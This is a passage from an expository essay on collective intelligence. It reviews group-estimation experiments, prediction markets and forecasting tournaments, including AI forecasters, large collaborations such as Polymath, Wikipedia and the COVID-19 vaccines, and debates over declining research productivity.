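Hidden-profile experiments exaggerate how often ordinary groups go wrong, because the experimenters arrange the facts so that everyone's first impression is mistaken. In most real decisions, the members' separate information will point roughly the same way, and a quick vote would do just as well as a meeting. Hidden profiles are the cases in which a meeting is worth holding. A group can therefore think its meetings work well, because they usually end in the right answer, even though its members rarely learn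 anything from them.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Groups that only exchange numbers have a different problem. Jan Lorenz and three colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of twelve, to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's individual estimates.

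When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became more similar and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. Someone who looked only at the final answers might easily overestimate how much the group knew, because the answers agreed so closely.

Page's identity shows how this can happen. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 98, 120 and 142. Their average is 120. If each moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 109, 120 and 131. The average squared error of the individuals falls from 723 to 481, but the average of their guesses is still 120. The variance falls from 323 to 81, so the spread of the guesses gives less indication that the group was unsure.

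Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result with 1,360 people online. They placed participants in networks and showed them their connections' answers. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate even as the estimates became more similar, because people with better initial estimates changed them less. In the example above, if the person who guessed 98 keeps that guess and the others move halfway to the average, the average falls from 120 to about 116.

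When one person was at the centre of the network and everyone else saw only that person's answers, the others moved their answers towards the central person's. This made the group's average more accurate if the central person's guess happened to pull it towards the truth, and less accurate otherwise.

Nobody was at the centre of Lorenz's groups either, so a centralised network doesn't explain their different result. His experiment had only twelve sessions and could easily have missed a modest improvement. The 2017 result seems the better guide to simple estimation, as long as people who know more are also less willing to change their estimates. But on a question with a popular wrong answer, the most stubborn people may be the most mistaken, and the same process would then pull the group away from the truth. Averaging can't remove shared errors of this kind. The Zurich finding about confidence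 holds in either case.

### When a group beats its best member

Abdullah Almaatouq and three colleagues (2021) tested whether a group's advantage depends on how complex the task is. Earlier experiments provided little evidence on this because their tasks, such as crosswords and moral dilemmas, differed in many ways besides complexity. Almaatouq's team used a single task, assigning students to dormitory rooms, and made it harder by adding students, rooms and rules about who could live near whom.

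First, 1,200 people did the task alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do similar tasks alone or in groups, and compared each group with an equal number of people working separately. On simple versions, process losses outweighed the gains from working together. On complex versions, the gains were larger than the losses, and groups were as fast as the fastest individual and achieved more per minute than the most efficient individual. They also tried more solutions and a wider variety of them.

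The groups' solutions were also better than those of all but the highest-scoring individuals, though the best solution came from a person working alone. The groups were more efficient because they reached good solutions quickly. But efficiency was measured in elapsed time, and as in Taylor and Faust's experiment, a group uses several people's time each minute.

This probably helps explain why the literature looks contradictory. Experimenters who pick simple tasks tend to find that groups waste effort, while those who pick complicated tasks tend to find synergy. This is mildly good news for organisations, whose problems are usually more complicated than a laboratory puzzle. But a group working on a room assignment can see its score, so members can tell at once whether a change helped. Officials choosing a pension policy have no such score and may disagree for years about whether a change helped.

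### Small groups of strangers

Nearly all of these experiments used small groups that existed for an hour or two. Most of the samples Rowe and colleagues reviewed came from laboratories, and no group had more than six members. In Blanchard and colleagues' experiment, 89% of the participants had never met their partner. The groups in these experiments had no managers or shared history, and their members usually had little to lose.

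Groups probably do better at some tasks when their members have worked together for longer. AI Impacts describes a 2015 experiment in which groups with a shared history detected deception better than newly formed groups. Earlier research had found that new groups were no better at it than individuals. People who know each other can learn who is good at what, and a pair needs that knowledge if its score depends on trusting the right partner.

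Familiarity could also make the hidden-profile problem worse. Colleagues who have read the same reports for ten years have more shared information to talk about, and someone whose career depends on the head of department may keep an awkward fact to herself. A student who will never see the rest of the group again has less reason to hold back.

Group size is a greater obstacle to applying these results to large organisations. Three people can hear everything the others say, so information in these experiments never had to pass through layers of management, where much of the delay and lost detail in large organisations arises. The results apply most directly to small groups inside an organisation, such as a board, a hiring panel or an emergency committee of people who have just met.

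## The track record of markets and forecasting crowds

Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments combine the judgements of thousands of people who don't have to meet, so they avoid some of the problems of small-group discussion. They are also easier to assess than most institutions, because every question gets a definite answer and anyone can check the forecasts against it.

### How a trade becomes a probability

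*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) recounts that US presidential election contracts traded at about 62 cents on the evening of 5 November 2024. Every buyer at that price needs someone to take the other side. If Ann thinks the candidate has a 70% chance of winning and Bob thinks 55%, Ann can buy a contract for 62 cents that pays a dollar if the candidate wins, and Bob can buy one for 38 cents that pays a dollar if the candidate loses. Ann expects to gain 8 cents and Bob 7, though only one of them will make money.

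Some traders influence the price more than others. If traders bet to maximize the long-run growth of their wealth, the price settles at their average belief, weighted by wealth. With $900 behind a belief of 70% and $100 behind a belief of 20%, the price would be 65 cents. Traders who forecast well gain money and therefore influence, which doesn't happen in a simple average. But traders can also be rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

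The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Before the 2026 Senate election in Iowa, a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance of winning. The price on Polymarket, a large prediction market, implied 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32.

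Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and reports a probability of *x* has an expected score of 0.7(1 − *x*)² + 0.3*x*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *x* is 0.7.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. The result is weak evidence for the superforecasters, whose forecasts Good Judgment sells. Iowa alone accounts for at least a third of the gap. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket's traders about the Democrats who won in Ohio and Michigan, and one national swing could explain all three results.

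Many studies look instead at calibration, which means that events with a forecast of 70% happen 70% of the time. Calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If half the events in a set happen, a person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 90% for half of them and 10% for the rest, and is right nine times out of ten, is just as well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09.

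### Elections in Iowa

The University of Iowa has run small real-money markets on elections since 1988. Joyce Berg and two colleagues (2008) compared the markets' prices with 964 polls from five presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time, and its advantage was particularly clear more than 100 days before the vote.

This comparison favors the market, because a poll measures how people would vote when it is taken, and early leads usually shrink. If a candidate is 12 points ahead in June and such leads typically halve by November, a sensible forecaster predicts a 6-point win. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien (2008) corrected the polls for this and found that the corrected polls outperformed the market. So the traders were good at turning polls into forecasts, but there is little sign that they had much information beyond the polls.

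### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a tournament in which academic teams forecast hundreds of geopolitical events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. According to Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* (2015), the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which the agency dropped the other teams.

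The project trained its volunteers briefly in probability, put some of them in teams, and each year moved roughly the top 2% into elite groups. These superforecasters kept most of their advantage in later years, so luck can't explain their success. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that they predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

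The project also gained accuracy from the way it combined forecasts. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and then pushed the average *p* away from 50%, for example with the formula

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The adjustment makes sense if each person bases their 70% on different evidence, since someone who had all the evidence would be more confident than any of them. This partly solves the hidden-profile problem without anyone having to mention what they know. If everyone has the same evidence, though, the adjustment only makes the group overconfident.

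Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 of the project's participants either to trade in a market or to state probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the probabilities, but less accurate than the weighted and adjusted average. So a price isn't always the best way to combine what people know, even when the methods are compared using similar people and the same questions.

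The superforecasters' often-cited win over intelligence analysts with access to secrets may reflect better forecasters or a better way of combining forecasts. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, while the project combined its forecasts with its best formula, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### Markets inside companies

Companies have used markets to forecast their own sales and deadlines. At Hewlett-Packard in the late 1990s, small groups of employees traded on future sales, and the market's forecast was closer to actual sales than the official one in six of eight cases. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the firms' experts.

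One study found that traders in Google's internal prediction market were too optimistic about outcomes good for Google. Another found that employees who sat near each other made similar trades, so a hundred traders in one building may supply much less information than a hundred independent traders would.

Few companies seem to have kept internal prediction markets running for long. One likely reason is that a price showing a 20% chance of meeting a deadline embarrasses the manager who promised to meet it, so a company may prefer not to publish such forecasts even when they are accurate.

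### Calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, and Polymarket have given researchers far more data than the Iowa Electronic Markets did. Constantin Bürgi and two colleagues (2025) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative and became more accurate as contracts neared their close. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. For example, buyers of a 5-cent contract lose 60% on average if it pays out its $1 only 2% of the time.

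*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* analyses 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on both exchanges. Prices in political markets stay too close to 50%, so an event priced at 70 cents happens more than 70% of the time. Short-term weather prices are too far from 50%. A reader therefore needs to know a market's subject and history to convert its price into a probability.

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that prices for sports contracts were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration near its end. It also found that Kalshi's combined contracts cost more than each team's chance of winning implies, and that the excess grows with the number of games. For example, if three teams in separate games each have a 60% chance of winning, a contract that pays $1 only if all three win should cost about 0.6³ = 21.6 cents.

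An analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about one million questions on four platforms. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This is a problem for using markets in government, where forecasts of consequential events such as wars matter most.

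### Thin trading and costly information

A thin market, one with few traders, can leave an obvious mistake uncorrected for weeks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *The Market Is the Reward* that prediction markets remain thin except on prominent questions, because trading follows human attention.

A sponsor can help by paying for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade. In a design by the economist Robin Hanson, the sponsor chooses a number *b*. If traders have bought *q* more "yes" contracts than "no" contracts, the price of "yes" is

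e^(*q*/*b*) / (1 + e^(*q*/*b*))

The price starts at 50 cents, and the sponsor can lose at most *b* ln 2, or $69 when *b* = $100. A trader who learns that the true chance is 80% can buy about 139 contracts for $92, which moves the price to 80 cents and gives her an expected profit of $19, too little to justify a week of research.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that this problem is general. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out at a cost, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would have no research to reflect. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough to pay the people who correct them. This qualifies Hayek's account of how prices spread knowledge whenever that knowledge is expensive to get. AI could reduce the error by making research cheaper, but it can't remove it while research costs anything.

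### Manipulation and insiders

Someone who wants a candidate to look popular can buy contracts on that candidate in a prediction market and push up the price. The standard reply is that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders, and that the chance to profit from manipulators gives those traders more reason to do research. Robin Hanson and colleagues found support for this in a 2006 laboratory experiment, where manipulators failed to make prices less accurate.

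Field evidence is less reassuring. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 markets on the play-money site Manifold and could still detect the effect on prices after 60 days, though it had faded somewhat. Markets with more traders were harder to move. Manipulation is therefore a bigger danger on obscure questions, where readers also have the least other information.

Observers often can't tell whether a large bet reflects manipulation or knowledge. In 2012 one trader on the Intrade exchange lost about $4 million backing Mitt Romney at prices well above what the polls justified. In 2024 a French trader bet tens of millions of dollars on Donald Trump, and many people suspected that he too was trying to manipulate the market. But he had paid for private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote, and he made about $85 million.

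Insider trading is harder to judge because it makes prices more accurate. In January 2026 a new Polymarket account reportedly made more than $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before US forces captured him. If the trader knew of the operation, the bet made the price a better forecast, but it could also have warned Maduro. Ordinary traders may also leave if they expect to lose to insiders, which reduces trading. Some contracts also give people a reason to cause the event they bet on, and Chen and colleagues would not let exchanges list those contracts.

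### Long horizons

At 4% interest, a contract certain to pay a dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. If the event is 90% likely, a trader should pay only 61 cents unless the exchange pays interest. Small pricing errors last even longer. If a contract costs 3 cents and should cost 1 cent, a trader who corrects it ties up 97 cents for ten years to gain 3.

Long-range questions are also a problem when forecasters are scored instead of paid, since a forecaster can't learn from a mistake that nobody will discover until 2050. In *Save 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose scoring such forecasts before the outcome is known, using intermediate indicators and comparisons with other forecasters, and labelling the scores as provisional. The label is wise because comparing forecasters with each other can reward agreement as easily as accuracy.

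### Governing by markets

Hanson has proposed using markets to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. Voters, through their representatives, would define a measure of national welfare. For each proposed policy, people would trade two kinds of contract on that measure, one that applies if the government adopts the policy and one that applies if it doesn't. If the price of the first were clearly higher, the policy would become law and the exchange would refund all bets on the second.

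The main objection is that a conditional price need not show what a policy causes. Suppose a central bank can make an emergency interest-rate cut, which always adds 1 point to growth. Half the time the economy is weak and would grow by 0% without a cut, and half the time it is strong and would grow by 3%. The bank cuts in 80% of weak periods and 20% of strong ones. Average growth is then

- with a cut: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6%
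- without a cut: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4%

Perfectly informed traders would set prices that imply growth 0.8 points lower if the bank cuts rates than if it doesn't, because a cut is a sign of a weak economy. A government that followed those prices would therefore reject a policy that works.

Hanson's suggested remedies include letting the decision-makers trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and making a small share of decisions at random. Randomising would fix the problem in principle, because traders can infer nothing about the economy from a random cut. But if only one decision in twenty is random and the exchange refunds every other bet, traders have much less reason to do research. A parliament is also unlikely to let a lottery decide whether to go to war.

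Futarchy has been tried only on a small scale. MetaDAO, an organisation that runs on a blockchain, has used it to decide proposals since late 2023, with the price of its own token as the measure of success. That avoids most of the difficulties, because the token has a price every minute, while a school reform may take twenty years to show results. In 2025 the blockchain network Optimism used play-money markets to choose projects for grants, and its traders greatly overestimated how much the projects would grow. No national government has tried futarchy. The closest the United States came was probably a Pentagon-funded market on events in the Middle East, which Hanson helped design. Officials cancelled it in 2003 after senators attacked it as betting on terrorism.

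### AI forecasters

In 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, where lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into parts, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

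There are two good objections to this result. The first, from Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so their current score is an extrapolation. The institute acknowledges this and plans a new round. The second is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none had demonstrably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. This applies to the superforecasters too. Two entrants who copied the price well would look equally skilled, so parity on these questions is weaker evidence of equal forecasting skill than it seems.

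Tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provide a cleaner comparison because professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same questions as the bots at the same time, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten Pros. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, so zero means equal performance. The last column below shows what each score would mean if the Pros had given 80% to the correct answer.

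| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the remaining gap between the Pros and the bots is far too small to distinguish from chance. In individual rankings, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The bots' improvement since 2025 is convincingly large, but a spring comparison on 99 questions could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

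Adding more bots made the team worse. The ten best scored −0.26 as a team in the summer, but all 274 scored −12.08. Many of the extra bots were less skilled, and bots that use the same few language models and news services may also share errors.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition matches. Still, the most plausible reading of these wins and the Metaculus tournaments together is that AIs and humans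 are roughly equal on short-term questions.

AI changes the speed and cost of forecasting much more than its accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, an organisation could buy a thousand forecasts for a few thousand dollars instead of ten million. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes FutureSearch's system taking five minutes to put the chance of halving US respiratory infections by 2040 at 7%, though it is too early to tell whether that was a good forecast.

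AI is weak on the kinds of question that governing by markets would require. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but still trail the best superforecasters. To measure causal forecasts, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. Long-term forecasts remain largely untested. Progress in AI has repeatedly surprised human and AI forecasters, who in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

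### Learning agents as market operators

AI systems already trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. A co-founder of the startup Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that AI will soon dominate these exchanges and leave little profit for ordinary people, though he has an interest in saying so. If he is right, prices may reflect public information more accurately, but people with local knowledge may stop trading.

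Chen and colleagues argue in their November 2026 paper that developers should also let learning agents run the market itself. Agents could quote prices, gather evidence and help settle contracts, and designers could adapt the trading rules to the participants. They call this a HyperMarket and insist that these functions be designed together, because each affects the others. For example, a payment that encourages useful evidence under one rule might encourage spam under another.

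They tested this in a simulation with a fixed budget and up to 60 contracts on the release dates of datasets. Designing the functions together instead of tuning them separately raised a combined measure of market performance by 79%, from 2.62 to 4.69. Much of the gain came from clearing trades in batches at a single price, which reduced the advantage of faster traders and turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2. Paying the evidence-gathering agent for each report, instead of for new evidence, raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world.

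These numbers come from 40 simplified worlds. In six worlds with Claude models as traders, batch clearing still improved overall performance but no longer protected slow traders. The researchers had also predicted that better evidence would reduce the need for human review, and it didn't. They never compared their market with a simple average of forecasts, the obvious simpler alternative. The paper therefore gives good reason to experiment with such markets but hardly any to deploy them. Its warning that an operator that trades in a market shouldn't also decide who has won seems sound whatever the results. The 2010 Flash Crash is another reason for caution about automating more of a market.

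### Questions that someone can settle

Markets are fairly general forecasters, since they can price an election, a hurricane or a film's takings. But a contract only works if people can agree on the answer. In 2025 Polymarket traders argued for weeks over whether Volodymyr Zelensky's jacket and trousers counted as a suit. A contract on whether a pension system is fair would be much harder to settle.

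Someone also has to decide what to do with a forecast. A council that learns a planned road has a 30% chance of flooding still has to judge whether to build it, and someone has to think of the alternative route. Traders could in principle compare complete plans, but a plan with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 versions, and almost nobody would trade on most of them. AI forecasters can assess all of them cheaply, but their conditional forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to choose between similar plans.

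Toby Shevlane of the forecasting company Mantic says the most advanced models can also generate their own questions. A system that identified a problem, proposed plans, forecast their effects and chose one would be much closer to a general intelligence than any market is. Most of its generality would come from the model that proposed the plans, and that model could probably propose them without a market.

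## The track record of large collaborations

A market can price a plan only after somebody has written it. Large groups have also worked on open-ended problems, where nobody could list the possible answers in advance. Four well-documented cases are a chess game, a series of mathematics projects, an encyclopedia and a set of vaccines.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the strongest chess player in the world, played one game over the internet against the World Team, a group of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

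Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996, so voting alone doesn't explain why the 1999 game was close. Microsoft, which hosted it, added a discussion board and four young advisers who recommended moves. Amateurs, chess clubs and grandmasters analysed different lines in parallel, many of them with chess programs. Irina Krush, an adviser who was already US women's champion at 15, combined their analysis in a tree of suggested lines and refutations, so people could see what others had already checked. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against the advice of the other three.

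Relying on one person contributed to the World's loss. Later computer analysis showed that the World could still have drawn at move 54, but it followed Krush's advice and played a losing pawn move. Another adviser had recommended a move that would have drawn. Four moves later, an email mix-up delayed Krush's advice and the voters chose a weaker move, though the game was already lost.

The timetable set the pace of the game, so better analysis could have improved the World's moves but not sped them up. Each pair of moves took two days: 12 hours for Kasparov, 12 for the advisers, 18 for discussion and voting, and 6 for checking the votes. At that rate 62 moves take 124 days, almost exactly as long as the game lasted.

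The World almost certainly played better than most of its members could have alone. Whether it played better than its best member is less clear, because the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who won a version of the world championship that summer, was sending Krush ideas. Kasparov also admitted that he had been reading the World's discussion board.

### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative" mathematics was possible, and invited readers to help find a simpler kind of proof of a known theorem. Under the theorem, if a noughts and crosses grid has enough dimensions, any set with a fixed share of its cells, however small, must contain a complete line. More than 40 people contributed, and after about seven weeks Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. Writing up the results took closer to six months.

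The eighth project has the best records, because its participants published their recollections as Polymath (2014), *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. Other mathematicians set out to lower that number:

| Who | Smallest proven bound | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, alone | 70,000,000 | |
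| Several people making small separate improvements | 59,470,640 | a few weeks |
| Polymath, first phase | 4,680 | about three months |
| James Maynard, alone | 600 | |
| Polymath, second phase, with Maynard | 246 | about eight months |

In the first phase, five groups worked in parallel on what Terence Tao, who led the project, called a factory production line. Two groups improved estimates of how evenly the primes are spread, and a third combined these estimates. A fourth used the result to find a number *k*, and the last searched for the narrowest suitable set of *k* whole numbers. The width of that set gave the new bound. For several weeks the groups improved their figures daily.

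Tao integrated the pieces by explaining each part of the argument in blog posts. The first draft of the paper was 163 pages long, and nobody had to absorb all of it during the research. Emmanuel Kowalski later checked the paper line by line and found only one minor mathematical mistake, though the referees found a few more. Kowalski warned that people could seriously doubt the correctness of a similar paper produced without a strong leader like Tao.

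The speed of progress depended on new ideas. At one point in the second phase, the team needed a measure of its method's efficiency to exceed 2. It rose from 1.845 to 1.937 and then 1.951, but stayed below 2 for weeks until somebody found a trick that raised it to 2.018. Maynard's solo advance also made the hardest part of the first phase unnecessary for bounding the gap. In his survey *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014), Andrew Granville tells students that they can now read Maynard's 23-page paper instead. But he also thinks that without the project there could have been thousands of papers, each improving the bound in a different way.

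The project had only a dozen or two active participants, so it is weak evidence about how thousands of people would work together. Kowalski found it close to an ordinary collaboration, except that anyone could join. Andrew Sutherland, another participant, said the problem was suitable because it was famous, it had a number that measured progress, it split into nearly independent parts, and the project had a very capable leader. Several other Polymath projects began with as much energy and then stalled. Some of their ideas were still useful, and Tao drew on those from one stalled project to solve its problem himself in 2015.

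### Wikipedia

Wikipedia began in 2001 as a side project of Nupedia, an online encyclopedia whose articles had to pass a seven-step expert review. Nupedia finished about two dozen articles before it closed in 2003. Wikipedia let anyone write and had roughly 20,000 articles after its first year. The English edition passed seven million in 2025. In 2005, *Nature* asked experts to compare Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* articles on 42 science topics. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*, which disputed the method.

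People can write Wikipedia in parallel because an article on tin hardly depends on the one on Tibet. Each article's regular editors merge other people's changes under site-wide rules, so nobody has to integrate the whole encyclopedia. This mostly avoids the coordination problems behind Brooks's law, but they still arise within a single article. Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut (2008) found that adding editors improved an article only if they coordinated suitably, and otherwise made it worse. When an article had many editors, having a few of them do most of the work helped, but more discussion did not.

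Wikipedia's speed depends on how soon someone notices that something needs doing. Editors can start an article on an earthquake within minutes, but a hoax about an invented Aboriginal god survived for almost ten years. The number of active editors on the English edition began to fall in 2007. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues (2013) found that the rules and automated tools editors had adopted to control quality as the site grew also drove away well-meaning newcomers, and they attributed much of the decline to this.

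Wikipedia covers more subjects than any person could know, but its editors do a narrow kind of work. They summarize published sources, because the rules forbid original research.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design two days later. Britain authorised a different vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. The previous record for fastest vaccine development was probably held by the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which took about four years.

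Thousands of researchers worked on rival vaccines in parallel. Companies overlapped stages that normally run in sequence, and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Each company integrated its own research, while governments coordinated the wider effort and took on much of the financial risk. The United States backed six candidates. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one would work was 1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%. The true figure was probably lower, because all six targeted the same protein and could have failed for the same reason.

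The speed depended mostly on the trials, since researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Suppose a trial has 40,000 volunteers, half of whom get a placebo, and 0.4% of unvaccinated people fall ill each month. If the vaccine prevents 95% of cases, the researchers will see 80 cases a month in the placebo group and 4 in the vaccine group, so collecting 168 cases takes two months. With 80,000 volunteers, it takes one month. Adding volunteers shortens the wait for cases but not the wait for side effects, and the US regulator wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their last dose.

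Designing Moderna's vaccine took two days, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the 326 days. The design was quick because researchers had spent decades on the underlying technology and had already learned from a related virus how to stabilise the target protein. Much of the thinking had been done in advance, as with Target's procedures for shoplifters.

### Failures and missing comparisons

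A single success proves a feat is possible, but famous successes don't show how often collectives fail. Benjamin Mako Hill studied eight early attempts at an online encyclopedia, and only Wikipedia became large. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but four decades and a great deal of money later, none had been approved.

A case history also can't show what a better-organised group would have done. In 2020 some researchers proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which might have shown sooner whether the vaccines worked. Nobody tried this before the first vaccines were authorised, so we don't know how much time it would have saved or what harm it would have done. We know that people can develop a vaccine in 326 days, but not how much faster they could do it.

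### Research productivity

Economists have tried to measure how much research achieves across whole industries, which avoids choosing only famous cases. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Sustaining that rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so their productivity has fallen more than 18-fold. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), so the growth rate would too if the number of researchers stayed constant.

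The result depends on how one counts ideas. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, the same data show productivity rising 64,197-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark. For chips, percentage growth seems the better choice, because two thousand extra transistors would have nearly doubled the number in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 but would make no noticeable difference to a chip today.

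For medicine, though, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved, not percentage growth in life expectancy. That is also reasonable, since an extra year is worth about as much to someone who would have lived to 75 as to someone who would have lived to 60. But Guzey and colleagues are right that results measured in different units don't support a single claim about ideas "everywhere". New fields could also offset a slowdown in existing ones. Bloom and colleagues check for this with productivity figures for the whole economy, but those figures also reflect recessions and regulation.

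### Harder problems or poor organisation

Even if research productivity has fallen as far as Bloom and colleagues estimate, the fall has at least two possible causes. A model by Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, helps to separate them:

growth rate = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(φ − 1)

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and δ is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at that moment. A lower λ means researchers duplicate or overlook each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder than the last.

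For chips, *L* rose 18-fold and *A* roughly a million-fold, while the growth rate stayed about the same. This fits λ = 1 and φ = 0.79, which would mean that researchers are as useful as ever but the problems are harder. It fits λ = 0 and φ = 1 equally well, which would mean that the problems are no harder but the extra researchers added nothing. Many values in between also fit, such as λ = 0.48 and φ = 0.9.

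In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz blamed the organisation of science and also argued that a field's limited attention goes mainly to papers that others already cite. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) later found that in larger fields, new papers do cite established classics disproportionately and rarely displace them. Another participant in the discussion replied that if organisation were the whole problem, shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would hardly slow it down, which seems very doubtful.

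The "burden of knowledge" is a version of the argument that problems are harder. Researchers have to learn more before they can add anything new, so they start later and specialise more. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* reports some evidence for this, and says that few people have investigated how much politicisation and hierarchy in science contribute to any decline.

To separate the explanations, we would need to change the number of researchers or how they work while the state of knowledge stays the same. Funders could do this by randomly giving similar research groups different budgets or rules. The closest studies so far suggest that organisation matters. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2011) found that biologists with long-term funding that tolerated early failure produced more highly cited papers than similar scientists on ordinary grants. But we can't infer from this how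 much of the 18-fold fall is due to organisation.

A rapid increase in AI researchers would be an unusually good test, because *L* would rise much faster than the problems could get harder. A hundred times as many equally capable researchers would make progress a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5.

### Team size

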